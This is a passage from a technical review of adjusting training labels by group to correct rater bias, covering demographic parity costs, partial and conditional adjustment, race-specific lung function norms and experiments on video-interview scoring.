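If the gap is real, the adjustment worsens calibration within each group. A model is calibrated within a group if the average true label of members with the same score equals that score. In the first row, the original model underrates group A by 0.2 because the features don't fully reveal who belongs to the group, and the adjustment increases this to 0.3. If the features did fully reveal the group, the original model would be calibrated. The adjusted model would underrate everyone in group A by half a point and overrate everyone else by half a point, so people with the same score in different groups would have true labels one point apart on average.

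If the whole gap is bias, the adjustment restores the best possible model that doesn't use the group as an input. That model's predictions for group A are still 0.2 too high, because group A's features are higher on average but its true labels are not.

The adjustment can also leave everyone's scores too low or too high. If annotators underrated group B by one point and rated group A correctly, the common mean would be half a point too low. A model trained on the recorded labels has the same overall error, so the comparison in the table does not change. However, a fixed cut-off would be too strict on average.

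These results assume a uniform shift. If annotators marked down only older women, raising all women's labels equally would correct the older women too little and the younger women too much. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, make a similar point about a US health-care algorithm that used patients' costs to represent their needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the labels understated their needs. They argue that equalising the labels between groups is not enough, because a correction has to change the labels of the right patients.

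Favier and colleagues treat fairness as accuracy in an unseen "fair world" and ask which corrections to biased data recover that world. In their model of label bias, the chance that a yes-or-no label is flipped depends only on the true label and the group. They show that, within each group, the biased probability of a "yes" is then a linear function of the true probability. If annotators reject a fifth of the qualified women and make no other errors, a woman with a 50% chance of being qualified has a 40% chance of a positive label. The equivalent bias in numerical labels shifts and stretches them within each group. Standardisation reverses this kind of bias, up to a common scale, if the true labels have the same mean and SD in every group.

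### Experiments with biased and unbiased labels

Testing these predictions requires two sets of labels for the same people, one biased and one closer to the truth, but the interview data have only one set. The available comparisons use yes-or-no labels and other fairness methods, but they test the same reasoning.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan created the second set by simulation. In one experiment they treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data on reoffending as the truth and introduced bias into a copy of them. They also resampled the test data so that each true outcome was equally common in both groups. They then used the biased copy to train ordinary classifiers and three kinds of fair classifier, including one with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing.

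The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this can look circular, since they assumed that the truth was fair. They reply that the result did not follow automatically, because a classifier can be fair without being accurate, for example by guessing at random.

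They also tested data in which the groups' true outcomes differed. On these data, fairness reduced accuracy when the label bias was small and improved it only once the bias was large enough. The formulas above give the same pattern, with the turning point where bias makes up half of the recorded gap.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 school students with both biased and less biased real labels. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each student would perform, and the less biased labels record how the student actually performed. Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the guesses with several fairness methods, one of which changes labels directly, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

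Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so an analyst who chose a method by its accuracy on biased labels could choose badly. However, this is one small dataset, and the school results are probably somewhat biased too.

Both studies suggest that a loss of accuracy on recorded labels is weak evidence against an adjustment. But a gap between groups can also arise because of who is missing from the data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses this case mathematically. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in group B never enter the data. A perfect classifier would then accept half of group A and only a third of group B, so requiring demographic parity on these data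 would rule it out.

Standardising numerical labels would cause a similar error. If strong candidates from group B are missing from the data, the remaining members' lower average label is accurate, and the adjustment raises their labels too far. When Wick and colleagues removed positive examples of one group from the training data, two of their three fair classifiers overcompensated, favouring that group and losing accuracy. The third avoided the problem by enforcing parity on a separate, unlabelled sample that represented the population correctly.

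Bias can even leave the groups' average labels equal. In another example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is qualified. Annotators wrongly reject half of the qualified people in group B, and two thirds of that group's unqualified people are missing from the data. A quarter of group B's remaining labels are positive, the same share as in group A, so equalising the groups' averages would correct none of the wrong labels.

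Blum and Stangl obtain better results with equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of people with positive labels in each group. They prove that the most accurate classifier under this constraint on the biased data is also the most accurate one on the true data. The proof assumes that both groups have the same share of qualified people, that errors are equally common in both groups and evenly spread, and that neither the label noise nor the disadvantaged group is too large. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions.

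They also consider demographic parity inadequate when bias only flips labels, but their counterexample does not apply to that case. If nobody is missing from the data, the perfect classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies parity. Wick and colleagues' simulations of label bias also favour parity.

### The lowest price of full parity

A mean adjustment often leaves a gap in the predictions, so its effect on accuracy is not the same as that of full demographic parity. Chi and colleagues show that if two equally large groups have label distributions of the same shape, shifted by a gap G, any model with full parity has an average squared error of at least G²/4 on those labels, or 0.25 when G = 1. This bound is on the total error, so it matters only for models that would otherwise be very accurate. In the example above, the error is 0.80 even without any adjustment.

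*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact extra error for models that may use the group as an input. It starts from the most accurate predictions, E[Y | X, S], and matches percentiles, as described earlier for labels. The best fair model takes each person's percentile within their own group and predicts the average, weighted by group size, of all groups' predictions at that percentile.

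The resulting common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the groups' distributions. Chzhen and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the smallest possible loss of accuracy under full parity. They assume that no single predicted value has a positive probability.

For normally distributed predictions, the barycentre is also normal. Its mean and SD are the weighted averages of the groups' means and SDs. With two groups, the price is

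q(1 − q) × [(difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)²].

Suppose first that the features predict the labels perfectly in the earlier groups, which have means of 60 and 50 and SDs of 10 and 8. The barycentre has a mean of 55 and an SD of 9. A prediction of 70 in group A and one of 58 in group B are each one SD above their group's mean, so both become 64. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 × (10² + 2²) = 26.

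This is why the weighted average of the group SDs distorts the labels least. Standardising to that average, 9, changes the labels by a mean square of 26.0, compared with 27.8 for FaiReg's overall SD of 10.34. Moving the means together accounts for 25 in both cases, so the choice of SD affects only the remaining 1.0 or 2.8.

The advantage of a common SD of 9 over FaiReg's SD can carry over to imperfect predictions. If the features explain 36% of the label variance in each group, the best predictions have SDs of 6 and 4.8, and parity raises the mean squared error by at least 25.4. A model that uses group membership and trains on labels with a common SD of 9 achieves this minimum. With FaiReg's SD, the increase is 26.0. If the features explain more of the variance in one group than in the other, neither version reaches full parity.

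The choice of common mean matters more when group sizes differ. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) compares three ways of weighting the groups. The table applies them to the same example with 80% of people in group A, counting only the change in means.

| Weights | Common mean | Change in group A | Change in group B | Average squared change |
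|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to group size | 58 | −2 | +8 | 16 |
| Equal for both groups | 55 | −5 | +5 | 25 |
| Inversely proportional to size | 52 | −8 | +2 | 52 |

FaiReg uses the first mean and FaiRegH the second. Proportional weights lose the least accuracy on average because they move the minority towards the majority. Chzhen and Schreuder regard the choice of weights as a social question that depends on the application. If the scores were salaries, for example, the choice would determine whose pay changed and by how much.

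Chzhen and colleagues also measured how much parity reduces accuracy on five datasets. They trained random forests, matched the percentiles of the predictions, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data. Unfairness in the table is again the largest difference between the groups in the share of cases below a given score.

| Predicted label | Error before | Error after | Increase | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
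|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.020 | 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 | 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055 | 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| School students' final grades | 3.59 | 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| University students' grades | 1.31 | 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On the crime data, the error rose by about as much as theory predicts. The two groups of communities are almost equal in size and have average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in means alone should therefore raise the error by about 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012, and the actual increase was 0.013.

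For the law students, the 39% increase looks too large for such a small initial difference between the groups. Some of it may come from the tuning procedure, which chose the fairest settings among those whose error was within about 10% of the lowest. Estimating the percentiles from limited data adds error too. All these errors are measured against the recorded labels, so they do not show whether the fair models were further from the truth.

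### Partial adjustment

Training on Y + t(Y* − Y), the adjustable version of the method introduced earlier, removes only a share t of the label gap. The predictable part of the adjustment is then multiplied by t, so the extra error on the recorded labels is multiplied by t². The prediction gap falls only in proportion to t. In the example with R² = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Share of the adjustment, t | Prediction gap | Extra error |
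|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Making half of the adjustment achieves half of the reduction in disparity between groups, with only a quarter of the increase in squared error. This is because small changes to the most accurate predictions barely affect squared error, and each further step increases it by more than the last.

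Chzhen and Schreuder prove a similar result for models that use the group and aim at full parity. Unfairness is again measured by squared Wasserstein distance. A model that keeps a fraction e of the most accurate model's unfairness must accept at least (1 − √e)² of the added error that full parity requires. The best model reaches this minimum by mixing the most accurate prediction and the fully fair one, with weights √e and 1 − √e. No other model that uses the group can be both fairer and more accurate. More training data does not reduce this added error, because it reduces only the error of estimating the model.

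Halving the unfairness therefore loses only about 9% of the accuracy that would be lost by removing it entirely. However, the unfairness measure squares the differences between groups, so halving it reduces the gap in average predictions by only 29%.

| Share of the mean gap kept, √e | Share of unfairness kept, e | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 71% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
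| 25% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

For normally distributed predictions, Tierny and colleagues show that the best partial correction moves each group's mean and SD the same fraction of the way towards the weighted averages. In the example with means of 60 and 50 and SDs of 10 and 8, moving halfway gives group A a mean of 57.5 and an SD of 9.5, and group B a mean of 52.5 and an SD of 8.5.

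Other definitions of partial parity spread the correction differently across the scale. Wang and colleagues compare the two groups' predictions at each percentile and derive the best correction under three limits on the differences.

- A limit on the root-mean-square difference shrinks them all by the same factor, for example to 1, 2.5 and 6.
- A limit on the average difference subtracts the same amount from each and sets small ones to zero, for example leaving 0, 2 and 9.
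- A limit on the largest difference only cuts off the big ones, for example leaving 2, 5 and 6.

An employer who invites only the top candidates might prefer the last kind if the largest difference is at the top of the scale.

Partial adjustment can also be the most accurate choice if only part of the gap is bias. With the uniform shift assumed earlier, the extra error against the true labels is

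((1 − t)G − H)² × q(1 − q) × R².

The extra error is zero when t equals the share of the recorded gap that is bias. If that share is uncertain, the analyst can minimise the expected error by setting t to the share's expected value. An analyst who thinks the gap is equally likely to be all bias or entirely real would choose t = 0.5. In the example, the extra error is then 0.0125 in either case. Adjusting fully or not at all would give an extra error of either 0 or 0.05, which averages 0.025.

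## When should a difference between groups' labels be removed?

Standardising labels brings them closer to the truth only if enough of the gap between the groups is bias, and an analyst can't tell how much is from the labels alone. Suppose group A's ratings average 60 and group B's average 50. The table lists four possible causes of this 10-point gap and shows what happens in each case if the analyst raises group B's average to 60.

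| Cause | Example | True averages of the people in the data (A / B) | Effect of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters or measures | Annotators take ten points off everyone in group B | 60 / 60 | Corrects the error |
| Real difference | Group B has less experience of the work | 60 / 50 | Overrates group B by ten points |
| Unequal earlier treatment | Group B attended worse schools and learned less | 60 / 50 | Overrates group B's present skills, but may match what its members would have achieved with equal schooling |
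| Selective sampling | Group B's strongest candidates applied elsewhere | 60 / 50 | Overrates the members of group B who remain, even if the groups are equal in the wider population |

The adjustment is the same each time because its formula contains only means and SDs. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help distinguish a real group difference from a labelling error, for a reason that does not come from a published source. If each recorded label is a true label plus an error shared by the whole group, Y = T + β_s, then subtracting any proposed errors from the recorded labels gives true labels that fit the data perfectly. The features don't help either, because the data contain the same combinations of features, labels and groups whichever errors are the real ones. Other evidence is needed, such as experiments on the raters or a second measurement of the same people.

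US professional standards for psychological testing do not treat a difference between groups as proof of bias. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, apply those standards to automated video interviews. They point out that a measure of height is not biased because it shows men to be taller than women. A score can be biased because it is influenced by something irrelevant, such as an accent in a rating of competence, or because it leaves out something relevant. A rater who is equally harsh on everyone is inaccurate but not biased, since the error is the same for every group.

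### Are the interview ratings biased?

The annotators of First Impressions judged strangers, so a natural comparison is with how women and men describe themselves. Weisberg, DeYoung and Hirsh (2011), in *Gender Differences in Personality Across the Ten Aspects of the Big Five*, found that women reported higher agreeableness, neuroticism and extraversion than men. The differences in extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were small or undetectable for the whole trait because women scored higher on some narrower traits within each and men scored higher on others.

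The annotators' impressions follow a different pattern from self-reports. Their largest gender gaps are in extraversion, at about 0.42 SDs, and openness, where self-reports differ little. Jacques Junior and colleagues report that, in pairs of one woman and one man, annotators chose the woman as more agreeable 49.7% of the time and as more emotionally stable 51.4% of the time. The expected gap in agreeableness is missing, and the gap in emotional stability is the reverse of the one in self-reports, where women rate themselves lower than men do.

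This mismatch suggests that the annotators relied partly on stereotypes or on how people present themselves on camera. It does not prove this, because self-reports have biases too, and people who post videos of themselves may differ from the volunteers in a personality study. For example, extroverted women may be more likely than other women to post such videos.

The interview score has no self-report to compare it with, but the racial gap in annotators' votes was larger among women than among men. When both speakers were women, annotators preferred the Caucasian speaker to the African-American one by 54.4% to 45.6%. When both were men, the margin was 51.2% to 48.8%. Whatever the cause of the gap, adjusting for race alone would therefore correct African-American women's scores too little and African-American men's too much.

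### Experiments on human graders

A more direct approach is to have many people grade the same interviews. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, did this with 100 interviews of job seekers, split almost evenly between women and men. The graders were 926 people in the United States and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each watched three randomly chosen interviews and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each candidate. Because the interviews were assigned at random, consistent differences between types of grader cannot come from the candidates.

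Graders who trusted their feelings more gave higher scores in both countries, as did those who believed more strongly in their own culture's superiority. Patriotic graders in the United States gave lower scores, as did graders in India who expressed more support for women's rights. The results for numerical ability are unclear because the paper describes its effect among American graders as positive in one place and negative in another.

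Most of these results concern how generous a grader is. Generosity creates no gap between groups if every grader sees a similar mix of candidates. A gap arises when a grader's traits affect women's and men's grades differently. Teodorescu and colleagues found such an effect in India, where graders' belief in cultural superiority interacted strongly with the candidate's gender, but found no similar effect in the United States.

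They also suggest that graders favoured men more in video than in audio. Their evidence is that the hiring software's score minus the human score rose for men on video. But a rise in this difference means that the graders scored those men lower.

They also conclude that the software corrects for human biases, because traits that raised the human score lowered the difference between the two scores. This reversal is automatic because the software's score doesn't depend on who graded the candidate, so anything that raises the human score lowers the difference by the same amount. Two of the five authors worked for the company that supplied the software and the interviews.

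The experiment by Teodorescu and colleagues could still help show how much of the gap between men's and women's interview scores comes from appearance and voice. They randomly assigned graders to watch the interviews, hear them or read transcripts, but had not yet analysed the transcript scores. If, for example, women scored 0.5 points below men on video and 0.1 below them in transcripts, appearance and voice would account for the other 0.4 points. Some of that difference could be legitimate for a job that depends on speaking well, but an employer could at least discuss whether it was.

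Checking that graders agree is much less informative, because graders can share a bias. Booth and colleagues recommend training annotators, using a diverse panel, monitoring agreement and removing outliers. They suggest that any group differences left after such steps reflect true ones, but a shared bias could also produce them. The company in Teodorescu and colleagues' study prepared its original training data by removing graders whose scores correlated below 0.5 with the others' and differed from them by more than one point out of five. If every grader took half a point off women's scores, they would all pass this check, and a single grader who did not would agree with the others slightly less.

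Software can also search for suspicious labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied outlines that people had drawn around objects in images, such as skin lesions, in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained a model on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and counted how often its confident predictions disagreed with the annotators' outlines in each group. The method also shows whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small. Its results are only indirect evidence, since the model can make systematic errors too. The correction step also requires a group whose labels the analyst trusts.

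Such an audit could miss the bias in interview scores entirely. If the features reveal gender, the model learns the annotators' bias, and its average prediction for each group then matches the average of that group's biased labels.

### Comparing ratings with later outcomes

Another check is to compare the ratings with a later outcome, such as job performance. If the analyst could measure the later performance of everyone rated, fairly and on the same scale as the ratings, then a ten-point gap between groups in ratings and a four-point gap in performance would mean that six points of the ratings gap were bias.

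Employers usually observe performance only for the people they hired. If they hired on the ratings alone, comparing people with the same rating avoids this selection problem. But even unbiased ratings contain noise, so the comparison needs a correction. Let G be the rating gap in favour of group A, and let ρ be the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance within each group that reflects real differences. Let D be how much better group B performs than group A at the same rating. If average performance rises in a straight line with the rating, the number of points by which the raters disadvantaged group B is

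b = D + (1 − ρ)G.

This formula does not come from a source, so its derivation follows. People with rating y in group s have average performance τ_s + ρ(y − m_s), where τ_s is the group's average performance and m_s is its average rating. Subtracting group A's value from group B's gives D = ρG − (τ_A − τ_B). The performance gap τ_A − τ_B equals G − b, so D = b − (1 − ρ)G.

For G = 10 and ρ = 0.6, the possible results are easy to interpret:

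| Performance at the same rating | Bias against group B, b | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Group A better by 4 | 0 | 10 |
| No difference | 4 | 6 |
| Group B better by 6 | 10 | 0 |

An employer who found no difference between the groups at the same rating might conclude that the raters were fair, even though the raters had taken four points off group B. The test also fails if managers judge later performance with the same prejudice as the raters, and it cannot measure performance below the hiring cut-off. Teodorescu and colleagues had no data on later performance. They suggest checking it after three or five years, and following rejected candidates' careers at other employers through sites such as LinkedIn.

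### Removing only the unexplained gap

Sometimes part of a gap has an acceptable explanation and the rest does not. Conditional adjustment removes only the gap left between people who are alike on an accepted explanatory variable. The formula is the same as before, applied separately at each value e of that variable:

Y* = (Y − μ_{s,e}) / σ_{s,e} × σ_e + μ_e.

Here μ_{s,e} and σ_{s,e} are the mean and SD for members of group s with value e, and μ_e and σ_e are the common mean and SD chosen for everyone with that value.

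Suppose a company rates the performance of 100 men and 100 women. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women hold senior posts, and the company accepts seniority as a reason for higher ratings. The table gives average ratings. For simplicity, both adjustments change only the means.

| | Recorded | Adjusted by gender alone | Adjusted by gender within each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior men | 72 | 64 | 70 |
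| Senior women | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| Junior men | 52 | 44 | 50 |
| Junior women | 48 | 56 | 50 |
| All men | 68 | 60 | 66 |
| All women | 52 | 60 | 54 |

Seniority explains 12 points of the original 16-point gap, and the other four are a gap between men and women at the same level. Adjusting by gender alone closes the whole gap but puts women 12 points above men at the same level. Conditional adjustment makes men's and women's ratings equal within each level and leaves the 12 points that seniority explains.

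*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) developed this idea for classification. In its example, a university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, but more women apply to medicine, which is harder to enter than computer science. The choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 percentage points of difference, but not the other 10. The paper also cites graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, and within departments there was a small bias in favour of women.

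Žliobaitė and colleagues set the common mean at each level to the simple average of the men's mean and the women's mean, because the average of everyone at that level would retain some of the bias. In the company example, the average of all senior staff is 71.2, since most are men, and the average of all junior staff is 48.8, since most are women. Using these averages would leave a gap of 13.4 points between men and women instead of 12, and would undervalue the jobs held mostly by women. FaiReg, applied within each level, would use these biased averages, while the weights in FaiRegH would give the correct values of 70 and 50.

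Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) extended the approach to linear regression and to several explanatory variables at once. They used propensity modelling, which estimates how likely each person is to belong to a given group from those variables. The analyst can then compare people with similar probabilities instead of looking for exact matches.

### Which explanations are legitimate?

The result depends heavily on which variables the analyst accepts as explanations for the difference. In the US census data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, which seems a fair reason for some difference in income. A variable recording whether someone is a "wife" or a "husband" explains much more of the gap, but mainly because it reveals gender. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of variables to the law and subject experts.

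*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker could game the system by choosing convenient explanations. Accepting more explanatory variables usually reduces the discrimination found, as *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) confirmed by adding them one at a time. But it also shrinks the groups being compared, which makes the results erratic. The worst discrimination score in those experiments came from a set of only 11 people.

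Accepting too few variables also causes problems. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) applied Žliobaitė and colleagues' relabelling method to the US census data, one variable at a time. Discrimination remained in 97 of 376 subgroups, partly because correcting for one variable can undo the correction for another.

An explanatory variable can itself result from discrimination. If the company in the example promoted men more readily than equally good women, seniority would explain 12 points of the gap but not justify them. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that past decision makers discriminated directly by group and not through other variables. An analyst who doubts that assumption would have to correct the promotions first or leave seniority out.

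### When group norms hide illness

Medicine has long scored people relative to their own racial group. Doctors test lung function by measuring how much air a patient can blow out and comparing it with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 by the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, also took race into account. Black people have 12–15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*.

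Suppose the expected value is 4.0 litres for a white patient and 3.5 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. If both blow out 3.0 litres, the white patient reaches 75% of the expected value and the Black patient 86%. With a cut-off of 80%, a common lower limit of normal, only the white patient counts as impaired.

Like group-wise standardisation, this practice treats the difference between the group averages as irrelevant. That is reasonable if the difference is harmless. But if pollution, poor housing or dangerous work damaged the lungs of many people in a group, its average includes the damage, and a result that is normal for the group can hide illness. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* attributes racial differences in health to racism and discrimination, not to innate genetic differences. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year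 in Review 2024* says that both genetic ancestry and environment affect lung function, but that race is a poor substitute for either.

The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung specialists, recommended in 2023 that laboratories stop using race-specific equations. The replacement, GLI Global, is a weighted average of the old equations, so everyone of the same age, sex and height has the same expected lung function. The switch could change whether 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. The number of people classified as having one type of impairment, low lung volume without a blocked airway, would rise by an estimated 141% among Black people and fall by an estimated 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

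But the same change could disqualify about 750,000 Black adults from firefighting. The old norms raised Black patients' scores, which helped them when a high score qualified them for a job but harmed them when they needed a low score to get treatment or compensation. Similarly, adjusting interview ratings helps a lower-rated group if employers use the ratings to decide whom to invite, but not if they use them to decide who needs training.

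The two sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. This is not very surprising, because such tests measure how well the scores rank patients, and a change of norm hardly alters the ranking within a racial group. It mainly changes who falls below a cut-off, and following the reclassified patients is a more informative way to assess that change. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* did so at one medical centre. Among Black patients, lung function in those whom only the new equation classed as abnormal changed over time much as it did in those whom both equations classed as abnormal. White patients whom the new equation moved to normal resembled those whom both classed as normal. In this case, the later outcomes support removing the race adjustment.

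Not all laboratories have switched to race-neutral equations. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, report an early 2024 survey of 66 doctors, nearly all of them lung specialists at universities. About 54% reported that their laboratory already used a race-neutral equation, and 64% favoured one. A quarter said the main disadvantage was the risk of misclassifying disease, including calling healthy people ill. The US Department of Veterans Affairs switched about 30% of its laboratories before pausing the transition.

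Workers' compensation in the US is also moving away from race-based lung assessments. Most states assess injured workers with guides from the American Medical Association, and the next update will drop these assessments, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*. The researchers who proposed the change also want a remedy for people who were underpaid because of the old equations.

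A similar dispute arose over the settlement that compensates retired players of the US National Football League for brain damage. Clinicians often compared players' cognitive test scores with norms that assumed a lower average for Black people. If the norm were 50 for white players and 45 for Black players, and dementia benefits required a score at least 15 points below the norm, a player who scored 33 would qualify only if he was white. Such norms are meant to avoid mistaking poor schooling for dementia, but race is a crude measure of schooling. Two retired Black players sued in 2020, the league agreed in 2021 to end the practice, and a judge approved race-neutral norms in 2022. Several hundred Black former players became eligible for payments or further treatment when administrators rescored their tests.

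### Parity when the difference is real

Some people favour equal average scores even when the labels are accurate. If group B's members perform worse because they attended worse schools, selecting on current performance carries that disadvantage into their careers. Comparing people within their own group gives more credit to someone who achieved a good result with fewer opportunities. It could also narrow the real gap over time if people learn on the job. Booth and colleagues treat this as a conflict between ideas of fairness, which statistical tests can't resolve. Equality gives each group the same outcomes, equity rewards merit, and need favours those who are worse off.

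The main objection to removing a difference is that people who perform equally then receive different scores. If the averages of 60 for group A and 50 for group B are accurate and both move to 55, someone who performs at 55 scores 50 in group A but 60 in group B. Žliobaitė and colleagues call such a result reverse discrimination. If the gap is entirely bias, though, leaving the labels alone does the same injustice to group B.

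*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) found that several leading methods for fair learning can cause reverse discrimination or change the influence of features associated with the group. The earlier hiring example, in which adjusted labels led the model to reward long hair, shows the second effect. The paper proposes removing the influence of the protected attribute while preserving that of the other features. This would keep any gap that legitimate differences in the features produce, so it would not satisfy someone who wants parity for its own sake.

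Adjusting scores by group average is also a crude way to compensate for disadvantage. Everyone in group B gains the same number of points, including those who went to excellent schools, while people in group A who went to bad schools lose points. If schooling is the reason for the adjustment, an organisation could measure it directly and give credit for poor schooling in both groups. It could also keep the unadjusted scores for deciding who needs training, since an accurate record of present skills is more useful for that than equal group averages.

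## How does it compare with changing the features, the training objective or the predictions?

A linear model trained on mean-adjusted labels still has a prediction gap of (1 − R²)·d·b because the adjustment does not remove the differences between the groups' features. An analyst can reduce this gap by changing the features, adding a fairness requirement to the training objective, or correcting the predictions. Some of these methods give stronger guarantees than label adjustment, but many require the organisation to know the group of every new person it scores.

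### Changing the features

The simplest change is to subtract each group's average from every feature. The features then have no linear correlation with the group, so a linear model makes the same average prediction for every group. In the earlier hiring example, the model gives work experience its within-group weight of 0.5 and ignores hair length.

Subtracting group averages also removes real differences between people. Suppose men average ten years of experience and women five. A man with eight years then counts as two years below average and a woman with seven as two years above, so she has the higher experience value in the model's input.

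Groups can still differ in spread and shape, and flexible models can detect these differences. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman and colleagues proposed a stronger correction, known as quantile repair. It applies the percentile matching described earlier to each feature separately, using the median of the groups' values at each percentile as the target. With enough data and no ties, each repaired feature has the same distribution in every group. The optimal-transport method that Langbridge and colleagues tested has the same aim, but it left some dependence on the group, especially in new data.

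Repairing features one at a time does not equalise the relationships between them across groups. Suppose two repaired features each have an SD of 1 in both groups, but correlate at 0.8 in group A and not at all in group B. A model that adds them produces scores with an SD of 1.90 in group A and 1.41 in group B, so more people from group A reach a high cut-off.

Adversarial learning also changes the features. It does not require new people's group membership, but on First Impressions it left most of the differences between groups in place.

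### Standardising or dropping gendered features

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of changing features, using data from mock video interviews. They recruited 733 people, mostly students, who each answered six questions. Trained raters used a five-point scale to judge how strongly they would recommend hiring each person and how well the person would perform. The researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings.

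They trained random forests on about 6,000 features describing the speakers' words, voices, faces and movements. The baseline model standardised each feature across everyone. A second version standardised each feature separately for women and men. A third repeatedly dropped the ten features that best predicted gender, until a model could predict gender little better than chance. This removed about a third of the verbal features, 94% of the vocal ones and nearly all of the visual ones.

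The table gives averages over 100 random splits, in the order baseline / standardised by gender / gendered features dropped. Accuracy is the rank correlation with the raters' scores. Gender predictability is the probability that a model rates a random woman as more likely to be a woman than a random man, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The adverse-impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one when an employer picks the top 10%.

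| Features | Accuracy | Gender predictability | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.87 |
| Words | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.60 / 0.80 |

Standardising by gender did not reduce accuracy, but it failed to hide gender when the model used all the features. It made gender much easier to predict from the word features. Booth and colleagues attribute this to differences in how men and women use language, but standardisation removes differences in average use. A likelier explanation is that most people never use most words. If 10% of men and 20% of women use a word, standardising by gender turns a count of zero into −0.33 for men and −0.50 for women,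 so a model can tell the speaker's gender from the value that replaces the zero.

Dropping gendered features hid gender, but it lowered the accuracy of the full model from 0.46 to 0.38. It also made the model equally accurate for women and men. The rank correlation was 0.09 higher for women in the baseline and 0.10 higher after standardising by gender.

The adverse-impact ratios are less informative than they look, because the top 10% contains only 52 people. By a calculation that is not in the paper, choosing 52 people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82. The three ratios for the full model are consistent with chance, and only the baseline for faces and movements, at 0.52, is well below that average.

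Adjusting the labels by gender would have changed almost nothing here, because the labels of the selected men and women already had nearly the same mean and variance. The experiment therefore shows how well each method hides gender, but not how well each would perform with biased ratings.

### Changing features and labels together

*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* combines both approaches. It uses affine maps, which shift and stretch the data, and it transforms all the features at once:

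X′ = T_s (X − m_s) + m.

Here m_s is the list of feature averages in group s, m is the list of overall averages, and T_s is a matrix. With a single feature, T_s is just the common SD divided by the group's SD, as in label standardisation. With several features, it is

T_s = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2),

where Σ_s contains the group's variances and covariances and Σ contains the common ones. The map therefore equalises the correlations between features as well as their averages and spreads. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0, the sum of the two features would have the same SD in both groups.

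Making the features independent of the group removes the group dependence that label adjustment leaves in the predictions. Predictions calculated from such features are also independent of the group, whatever model and training labels the analyst uses. In the linear formula, d and R² are both zero, so no prediction gap remains.

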